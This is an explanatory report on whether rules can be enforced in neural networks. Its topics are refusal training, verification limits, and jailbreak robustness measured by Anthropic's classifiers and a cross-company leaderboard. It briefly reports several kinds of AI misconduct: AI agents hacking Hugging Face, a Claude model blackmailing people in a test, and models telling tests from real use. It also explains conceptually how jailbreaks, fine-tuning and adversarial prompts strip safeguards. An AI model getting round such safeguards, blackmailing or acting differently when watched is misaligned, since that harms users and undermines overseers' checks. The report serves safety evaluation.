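# Technical feasibility of enforcing behavioural rules or government access in neural network models

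## What enforcing a rule in a neural network means

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training process sets the numbers it multiplies by; programmers don't write them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large neural networks, and the companies that build them want some of their behaviour to stay fixed, such as never helping anyone make a nerve agent. Enforcing such a rule means making it hold against people who are trying to break it. The difficulty depends largely on their access to the network, because someone typing into a chat window can only control the input, while someone with a copy of the network on their own computers can change any number in it.

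### How a network computes

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, starts by cutting text into short pieces called tokens and replacing each token with a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through many layers of small computing units, which engineers call neurons after a loose resemblance to brain cells. In the simplest design a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum:

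$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$ are the incoming numbers, the $w$ are the weights, $b$ is another learned number that shifts the sum, and the result $a$ is the neuron's activation. A common choice for $f$ replaces every negative sum with zero. For example, if a neuron has inputs 3 and 1, weights 0.5 and −2, and $b = 0$, the sum is −0.5 and the activation is zero. If the second weight is raised to −1, the activation becomes 0.5, which the next layer receives as input. A large model has billions of such weights.

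The weights stay the same for every input, but the model computes new activations each time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how layers build on one another in an image model, where early layers respond to edges and simple shapes and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. Most leading models also have a mechanism called attention, which uses learned weights to draw on the most relevant parts of the input. The last layer of a language model produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

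### How training puts a rule into the weights

Training sets the weights in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each error an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, including text about nerve agents if its training data covered them.

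Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. A developer who wants a model to follow the nerve-agent rule can pair requests for nerve agents with polite refusals and train the model until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. Reinforcement learning, also used at this later stage, rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises the rest. Both techniques make the model likely to refuse requests that resemble the training examples, but the developer has to test how far this tendency extends to requests that look different.

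In ordinary software, a rule can be a line of code such as "if this account is not on the list, deny access". A programmer can find that line, test it separately and set permissions so that nobody else can edit it. A trained neural network has no such line. Its refusals come from weights that it also uses for other tasks, such as answering chemistry homework, so there is no separate rule to lock. A developer can digitally sign the whole file of weights, which lets anyone check whether a single number has changed. But the signature does not show how the network will respond to an untried input, and it does not stop anyone from running an altered copy.

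Developers write rules down in plain language. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and the company uses the text in training. The document acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. It also gives a reason to be cautious about training in narrow rules. If a model learned to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic came up, even when this didn't help the person, it might generalise this into a habit of putting self-protection ahead of people's needs. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding and gives no measurements in the document. If this is right, adding one rule can change behaviour unrelated to that rule.

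The company therefore prefers to train judgment and keeps only a short list of "hard constraints", one of which forbids giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. It says firm rules make most sense where errors would be very serious, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation. A rule against helping people make nerve agents clearly qualifies, but someone still has to decide what counts as help. Some pesticides are chemically close to nerve agents, and doctors need to know how nerve agents act to treat victims. Testing the rule requires a human or machine judge to decide which answers broke it, so the test is only as reliable as the judge's decisions.

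### Whom the rule has to bind

Users have the least access. They see the model's replies and control only their own messages. They cannot see the weights or activations, and usually cannot see the product's standing instructions. But they can rephrase a request, repeat it or split it into steps that look harmless, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these methods sometimes still work. An input that gets a model to break a rule in this way is called a jailbreak.

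An operator is a company or person that builds a product on someone else's model, typically by sending requests to the developer's servers. Operators write the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. Under Anthropic's scheme, they can restrict the model's default behaviour, for example by stopping an airline's assistant from discussing the weather, or loosen it within Anthropic's usage policies, for example by allowing violence in a fiction-writing app. They can also give users permissions up to the level of their own. The model receives most of this as text, which is easy to fake. Anthropic wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, because people may imitate the company. Some developers also offer operators fine-tuning as a service, which changes the weights without handing them over. Such fine-tuning can be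 enough to override safeguards, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

A weight-holder is anyone with a copy of a model's weights, whether from a public release (an open-weight model), delivery to a customer, or theft. A weight-holder can read every weight, record every activation, retrain the model and run it without the developer's external filters. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might do this by their means, from ordinary users with ready-made tools, through skilled developers and professional teams, up to organisations with resources like the original developer's. One capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download, so a rule meant to bind weight-holders has to withstand the most capable person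 who is willing to share.

The developer sees everything and can retrain the model at any time, so a rule inside the weights binds the developer only as long as the developer leaves it there. A stronger constraint has to come from outside the model, through a contract, a law, or equipment that someone else controls. The developer also has less control over a copy that a customer runs on its own machines, because changes may have to wait until the customer installs an update.

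A government can use an AI system as a customer, write rules for it, or seek to inspect it or stop it. It usually sees only what companies choose or have to disclose, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers know little about how companies build and safeguard the most advanced models, especially those used only internally. Governments took up enforcement and access in 2026 partly because AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, that summer. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) surveys US bills, including an AI Kill Switch Act that would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. The Pentagon faced the issue as a customer, in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of Claude. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply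 Chain Risk* (2026) reports that an appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter the model to block work the Pentagon considered authorised.

### Where a rule can sit

The earliest place to enforce a rule is the training data. A developer can remove hazardous material before pre-training so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences, because the model has no dormant ability for a later user to restore. However, someone can still supply the missing information at the time of use, for example by connecting the model to a document collection.

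Fine-tuning puts the rule in the model's weights, so every copy of the model includes it. Anyone who has the weights can try to remove the rule through further training. They have an advantage because undoing fine-tuning does not require repeating pre-training, which needs far more computing power.

A rule can also act on the activations while the model runs. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from them, such as whether the text concerns weapons. Steering changes the activations to change the output. Both usually depend on extra software alongside the model, and whoever runs the model can leave that software out.

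Filters operate outside the model, as part of the system that people use. A safeguard classifier, often a second, smaller model, checks the main model's inputs and outputs and can block either. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with content processing, web access and a chat interface. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the filters with no effort. Tse and colleagues still recommend publishing filters together with open weights, because the filters prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated misuse.

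The serving software surrounds all of this. It receives requests, checks accounts and passes text to the model. It is ordinary code, so here a rule can be a line in a program. For example, the software can reject any request without a valid key or block an AI agent's connection to the internet.

Finally, a rule can be enforced in hardware. Weights could stay encrypted until an authorised key unlocks them on the chip, though Tse and colleagues note that no one has demonstrated this at the scale of the most advanced models. Control through power and network connections is cruder. In *AI Kill Switches*, written with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out that a hardware intervention can be as small as disconnecting one chip or as large as disconnecting a data centre. They also stress ownership, because the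 party with the technical power to act at each level may not be the developer.

Serving software and hardware can apply a rule exactly, but only to things like keys, accounts and electric power. Models and classifiers can distinguish a question about nerve agents from one about pesticides, which a chip cannot do, but they sometimes make errors.

### What counts as holding

People who call a rule "enforced" may have any of three grades of assurance in mind.

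A proof shows that no input of a stated kind can lead to a forbidden output. It needs a mathematical definition of what is forbidden, and "helps make a nerve agent" has none. It also has to reason about whole sets of inputs at once, because there are too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{1000}$ possible 1,000-token prompts, or a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros. A proof is far more manageable for a permission check in the serving software, because the rule is short and exact.

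Tests can measure how much time, money, computing power or skill attackers needed to break the rule. The result is an upper limit on what breaking it requires. If testers took 40 hours to find a jailbreak, somebody else may know one that takes two hours.

An observed failure rate is the share of attempts in which the rule broke. If 10,000 test prompts produce no failures, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. That estimate applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and an attacker's prompts are not. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a failure. If a rule fails once in 1,000 tries and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 of them succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Tse and colleagues therefore treat ordinary tests of inputs and outputs as only a lower bound on how badly a model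 can behave. *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a failure rate measured in the laboratory may not carry over.

The grade of enforcement needed depends on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. One failure in 1,000 is tolerable for a rule against swearing, but a single complete and correct answer about how to make a nerve agent may be all that an attacker needs.

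The table takes the rule "never help make a nerve agent" and sets out what has to be settled for each party.

| Party | What the question becomes | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Can any wording, or enough attempts, draw usable instructions out of the model? | Failure rates on hostile prompts; hours that expert testers need to find a jailbreak |
| Operator | Can a system prompt or purchased fine-tuning switch the rule off for a whole product? | The same tests, repeated under hostile system prompts and after fine-tuning |
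| Weight-holder | How much work removes the refusals, or restores missing knowledge, while the model stays useful? | Examples, computing time and money that the cheapest known removal takes |
| Developer | Would anyone notice if the company retrained the model without the rule, or ran an exempt version for itself? | Outside inspection, with evidence that the inspected model is the one in use |
| Government | Can an agency get a version without the rule? Can an authority check the rule, or stop the model if it fails? | Contract terms, inspectors' access and timed shutdown drills |

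## Trained rules and the limits of proof

A trained rule is a tendency that a model acquires from examples and feedback, whereas a programmed rule is an instruction that a computer carries out every time the program reaches it. A bank's software, for example, compares every transfer with the account's limit. A model trained to refuse requests for nerve agents makes no such comparison. Training has only made the opening words of a refusal very probable after requests like those in the examples.

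### How training instils a rule

Refusal training pairs forbidden requests with refusals. It also needs harmless requests that look similar, such as a question about pesticides, paired with helpful answers, or the model may start refusing everything that mentions poison. Feedback then extends the lesson beyond the written examples. People compare two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the main model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. These scores only approximate what people want. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites experiments in which training harder to raise such scores first improved the answers and then made them worse.

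Nobody can write examples for every situation, so companies also use documents that set out general principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers against written principles, and its judgements replace some human ratings. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) serves a similar purpose for its models. It ranks its principles by authority, so that in ChatGPT, for example, personalisation should never override anything ranked above a "guideline".

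How well a trained rule generalises depends on the training material. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes an attempt to stop Claude from blackmailing people in a test. Training on prompts very similar to the test cut the blackmail rate significantly but did not improve results on a separate, held-out assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably did improve behaviour in situations unlike the training material. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a good score on a test resembling the training material is weak evidence that a model has learned the underlying rule.

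### How consistently models follow their documents

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published by OpenAI in March 2026, tested six models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, an operator tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. A grading model scored each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%, and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, the highest of the six. The failures came on everyday requests, with no one trying to trick the model. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, which is a reason for caution about its first place, although researchers checked the grading instructions against human verdicts. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight the clauses by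 importance.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted individual obligations from the stricter parts of OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, then wrote four test prompts for each, ranging from a direct request to an adversarial one. GPT-4o broke obligations that the Model Spec states as hard constraints in 58 of 160 prompts, or 36%. Two Claude models, tested on Anthropic's constitution, broke the rule being tested in none of 88 prompts and 3 of 87.

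That comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because OpenAI's document is harder to satisfy. The same two Claude models failed on the Model Spec's hard constraints about 19% of the time. GPT-4o is also sixteen months older than the version of the document it was tested against. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after that version, had a violation rate of 32% on a matched set of prompts, compared with 42% for GPT-4o.

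The violation rates depended heavily on which model judged the answers. When Rhodes and Singer had three models grade the same sample, GPT-4o's rate was 22.5%, 35% or 42.5%, although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. Their extraction also tended to drop qualifications from the rules, which inflates the violation count. They left out 88 obligations because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. They expect models to follow such rules most reliably, so their percentages don't apply to the nerve-agent rule, which is of this type.

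*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes scenarios that force a choice between two values from a list of 3,307. Where models from different companies disagreed most, the researchers often found a problem in the Model Spec, such as conflicting principles. Failures in those scenarios may therefore be the fault of whoever wrote the rule. Outsiders also have trouble finding out which clauses a company has tested. For example, GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, discusses how to prevent destructive actions but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

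Suppose that training got much better and a rule failed only once in a million requests. A service that handles a billion requests would still see about a thousand failures:

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$$

The average number of failures depends on which requests the rate refers to, not on whether failures are independent or clustered. If one request in 100,000 concerns nerve agents, a billion requests include 10,000 about them, and a failure rate of one in a million among those gives an expected 0.01 failures. The rate for attackers' requests could be much higher. Such a low rate would also be hard to establish by ordinary testing, because showing it with 95% confidence takes about three million test prompts without a failure.

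### What formal verification proves

Formal verification attempts to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set, rather than testing a sample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the usual form of the problem, in which a tool is given a network, a condition on the input, a condition on the output and a time limit. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the input condition might be that no pixel differs from a given picture of a 7 by more than a small amount, and the output condition might be that the network still classifies the picture as a 7. The tool returns a proof or a counterexample, or it runs out of time.

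A small network shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and the output

$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1)$$

The function $\max(0, x)$, called a ReLU, is the one from the previous section that turns negative sums into zero. Suppose the task is to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives at most 1, and adding the two gives $y \le 2$. That bound is true but too loose to prove the limit, so the tool can split the problem into two cases. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the second ReLU gives zero and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. The same reasoning gives at most 1 in the other case, which completes the proof.

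Splitting also makes exact verification hard to scale. Each ReLU either passes its input on or gives zero, so a network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it in a large family of equally hard problems. No one knows a method for any of them that avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and a fast method for one would solve them all.

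Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. The puzzle is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not C" becomes $1 - C$, and "A or B or D" becomes $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - A - B - D)$, which equals 1 if at least one of the three is true. To rule out in-between values, the network also outputs $x - \max(0,\, 2x - 1)$ for each input $x$, which between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends. Checking whether some input makes every clause 1 and every one of these extra outputs 0 is a verification problem, and such an input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

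Real networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, splits a ReLU only when necessary. They used it on the prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each of its networks has 300 ReLUs. A typical property is that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold (ACAS Xu chooses the advice with the lowest score).

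Current tools can verify more than earlier ones. The 2025 competition had seven finalists and used 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, with at most six hours of total computing time per set. The problems covered networks ranging from ACAS Xu to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though the tools did not necessarily solve every problem for each network. A proof for such an image network usually concerns small changes to one picture. One finalist, NNV, also offered a method that scales better to large networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

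Large language models have billions of weights, and their attention mechanism makes verification harder still. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that for one simplified kind of transformer, the design behind most language models, checking whether two models behave identically is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that in the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the models. The paper still encourages attempts at verification in practice, since worst cases need not be typical. But no competition problem comes close to requiring proof of a property of everything a chatbot might write.

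### Why "harmless" is hard to state

A rule that keeps a network's output within a range can be easy to enforce. If the output must be a number between 0 and 1, a programmer can add a final step that replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The proof that this works takes one line and holds for a network of any size. Melo, Máximo and colleagues use this example and generalise it in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). If a program can decide whether any given output is acceptable, the system can run that program on every answer and substitute a safe reply for any answer it rejects.

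Enforcement then depends on the judge. A formula can compare an output with 1, but whether a text is harmful depends on facts outside the text. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless at first, but the same output no longer looks harmless once a new pathogen appears that relies on nearly the same binding. People also disagree about which harms count and how much risk is acceptable, and their views change over time.

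A developer can replace "harmful" with "flagged by this classifier", which is a precise condition. A proof would then show that no flagged answer reaches the user, but the classifier would still make mistakes. Safeguard classifiers work on this principle. Some theoretical results show limits on what any efficient filter can detect.

### Using the law as the rule

Law is an existing rulebook with some democratic authority. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer as well as a human expert could) should refuse illegal actions even when the person they work for orders them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this serves their principal and the risk is worth it. The paper's main concern is government, where officials can refuse to follow unlawful orders and automation could remove that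 safeguard. An agency would have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it in a government role.

The proposal doesn't require anyone to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can already read and reason about laws with some reliability, so training can aim at a general disposition to obey. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that they take this idea from the law of agency, under which a human agent keeps an independent duty to obey the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that an agent's actions will either comply with the law or violate it, even though courts have not settled who is liable for them.

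The idea works best for plainly criminal acts, such as emptying a stranger's bank account. Web scraping is a harder case, for example when a company tells its agent to copy thousands of public profiles from a networking site that has sent a letter forbidding it. US federal law prohibits access to a computer "without authorization". In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court concluded in 2022 that collecting publicly visible profiles probably doesn't break that law. Later the same year, a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Neither ruling binds courts in other parts of the country.

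An instruction to obey the law doesn't settle what the agent should do here, because refusing means adopting the website's reading of the statute and proceeding means adopting the company's. O'Keefe and colleagues partly allow for this. They are unsure which laws an agent should follow, accept that it might sometimes run a legal risk, and suggest that it could consult lawyers in hard cases. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the statute doesn't specify. Testers also have no agreed right answer to grade the agent against. The stakes are higher when the agent's principal is a government. The agent cannot act as a check on the government if it accepts the government's own view of what is lawful, but rejecting that view means applying a legal interpretation that came from its developer's training.

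Rhodes and Singer used a panel of models to judge which obligations an AI assistant could itself keep or break in a single reply or action. The panel classified 68% of the obligations in the companies' own documents as such, but only 25% of those in financial conduct rules, since most regulation binds firms. For example, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, even when the chatbot itself makes the disclosure.

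### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers argue that even a perfectly defined rule would be impossible to verify. They rely mainly on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

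Melo and colleagues apply this to AI with a proof by contradiction. Suppose a verifier exists that correctly classifies any AI program as "aligned" or "misaligned". Someone could then write a program that contains the verifier and runs it on the program's own code. The program misbehaves if the verifier returns "aligned" and behaves perfectly if it returns "misaligned", so the verifier is wrong in both cases and cannot exist.

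The argument is valid, but it requires the verifier to handle every conceivable program, including ones written to defeat it, and never to answer "don't know". A developer needs a proof about only one system and can choose a design that makes the proof easier. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a "Turing-complete AGI", one that can run any program given enough memory, is undecidable. This is true of a procedure meant for the whole class, but it does not rule out proofs about a particular member, just as people can prove that many individual programs will finish even though no procedure can settle this for all programs.

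The theorem also assumes that programs can run forever and take inputs of any length. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token and accepts prompts only up to a maximum length. In principle, a computer could test every prompt, so the question is decidable. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this, but also that there are too many prompts to test in practice. Running the model in an open-ended loop, as an AI agent does, can make the question undecidable again unless the number of steps is capped. They conclude that engineers should build systems from parts with proven properties, because proving the properties of an arbitrary finished system won't work in general.

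Großmann is more pessimistic. He accepts that these are worst-case results and that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable, but argues that no one can guarantee alignment across open-ended use. For today's large models he is right in practice, mainly because the networks are so large and the goal is so vague, and undecidability adds little to the difficulty.

### Can some prompt always bring a behaviour back?

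Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask what training leaves behind when it makes a behaviour rare without removing it. They summarise their answer in strong terms: if a behaviour has any probability above zero, some prompt can trigger it. The theorem needs more than that. Its premises are:

1. Every sentence has a true score between −1 and +1 for the behaviour in question, such as politeness. A model's behaviour is the average score of the sentences it would produce.
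2. Before any prompt, the model is a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$, so that $P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$. The bad component's share, $\alpha$, can be tiny but not zero.
3. The bad component stays bad after every possible prompt. Its average score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$.
4. The components keep writing differently. Each new sentence drawn from the bad component favours that component over the good one, by more than $\beta$ on average on a logarithmic scale.

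The attacker's prompt $s$ is a run of sentences typical of the bad component. The model continues the text according to which component fits it better, and the odds change as in Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\text{share of } P_-}{\text{share of } P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

With each sentence the last fraction typically grows by a factor of at least $e^{\beta}$, so it eventually outweighs even a very small $\alpha$. To bring the average score within $\epsilon$ of $\gamma$, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

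$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

If the bad component's share is one in a million, $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences suffice. Making the component a thousand times rarer raises the number of sentences only to five.

Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They could not extract a bad component from it, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and fed the copy's sentences to the original. From their measurements, they predicted that the original would change after about three sentences, and it did start to behave badly at around that length. A protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours were mild, such as disagreeableness, and the model is now three years old.

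The mixture premise is easy to grant, because anyone can split a probability distribution into two parts on paper. Assuming that one part stays bad after every prompt is much stronger. A model might produce a rude sentence once in a million replies because the software happened to pick an unlikely token, and then return to normal. Rudeness would have a probability above zero, but there may be no lasting rude component for a prompt to bring out. Wolf and colleagues leave to future work the question of how well real models fit their assumptions. Jailbreaks that tell a model to play a villain suggest that some do, at least roughly.

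A hostile prompt also may not always shift the odds. Chat models learn to respond to bad text from users with refusals, so a page of abuse from a user need not make an abusive reply more likely. The Llama 2 result is evidence against this objection for that model, but better training might strengthen the objection. The nerve-agent rule raises a separate problem, because the theorem concerns the average score of the next sentence, and a sentence can score badly by sounding eager to help with a weapon even if its chemistry is wrong. Shifting the odds also cannot supply knowledge that developers have removed from the training data.

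The proof also builds its prompt from a component that an attacker doesn't have. Wolf and colleagues showed that a fine-tuned copy of the model can replace that component, which is easy with an open-weight model and harder with one that a company keeps on its own servers. They suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model, but a limit of four or five sentences would make the model useless for most work. The theorem covers only a model with fixed weights answering on its own, not services that check each answer before sending it or close an account after repeated attacks.

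## Jailbreak robustness: holding a rule against users

Jailbreak robustness is how well a complete service, including any checks around the model, enforces a rule when users try to get around it and can only send inputs and read the replies. Testers measure it by attacking the service and recording how many attempts, hours or dollars a successful attack took.

### One answer or a reusable method

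A wording that gets a model to answer one forbidden question may fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing models at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Davies explains that universal jailbreaks matter because some harmful projects take many exchanges with a model. If a weapons project needed 20 answers and each took five hours of fresh work, the attacker would need 100 hours. With a universal jailbreak that took five hours to find, the other 19 answers would take almost no extra work.

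The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks had political consequences in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US government put export controls on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the company objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A narrow jailbreak is usually less serious than a universal one, but it can still be dangerous if it gives an attacker the one step they were missing.

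### Judging the answer together with the question

Anthropic's main defence against universal jailbreaks is Constitutional Classifiers, which it introduced in 2025. The company trains them on artificial examples based on a written list of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This list is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's character. The first version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer.

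The second classifier's weakness was that it was not given the question. A sentence such as "use the second one, but double the amount" could come from a cake recipe or from instructions for something dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement, an "exchange classifier" that judges the answer together with the question. It first reads the prompt. Then, as the model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens in light of the whole conversation and can stop the answer partway. This used about 50% more computing than the older pair, because a larger classifier read the answers.

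To save money, Anthropic split the work into two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first stage can afford many false alarms, since a false alarm there costs only a second look. The small classifier is about a third of the size of the large one, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage. If checking one exchange with the large classifier costs 1 unit, the average cost is

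$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, so it was the obvious place to look for further savings.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which reads signs of harmful content from activations that the model has already computed and therefore costs almost nothing to run. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

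$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

On recorded jailbreak attempts, combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that two classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a classifier's, so the probe and the classifier can each catch some attempts that the other misses.

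### How well the classifiers held

Anthropic tested each version through a bounty programme in which testers tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

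| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Methods that answered all eight questions | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
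| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The only high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover. Testers of the older system reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four methods that got answers to all eight questions.

The final version looks strongest, but its gain in robustness is much less clear than its reduction in computation. The counts are small, and at the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up three or four vulnerabilities instead of one. If the two systems were equally hard to break and each query were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the final version's favour about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and bounty payments before testing the two-stage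 version.

No one in the bounty programme found a method that answered all eight questions on the two-stage version, but a footnote in the paper says that expert testers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result of a bounty programme therefore depends on who takes part and what tools they use. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a comparable attempt on the final version.

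A safeguard also has to let harmless requests through, since a filter that refused everything would be perfectly robust. Anthropic ran the final version on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the system that Anthropic first published, though in their own tests the older pair flagged only 0.073%. Even at the 0.05% rate, the system would refuse about 500,000 of every billion requests. If 10,000 of the billion were real attempts to get help with weapons and the system caught all of them, 98% of its refusals would still fall on other people. Scientists probably receive a disproportionate share of these refusals, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

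Jailbreaks can also make a model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other, close to the 25% expected from guessing. An attacker who got past the classifiers this way might therefore receive poor instructions. But this protection may not last, since more recent research suggests that the loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable.

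### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Anthropic designed these tests for its own product. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares four leading models from different companies, all tested with the same attacks in July 2026. Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidates. Of these, 1,000 were random combinations, and one experienced tester chose the other 500.

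The candidates faced 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every candidate on every request would have been too expensive, so Timm and colleagues first tried each one on eight requests per domain. Candidates that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that passed again faced all 72. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain.

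| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
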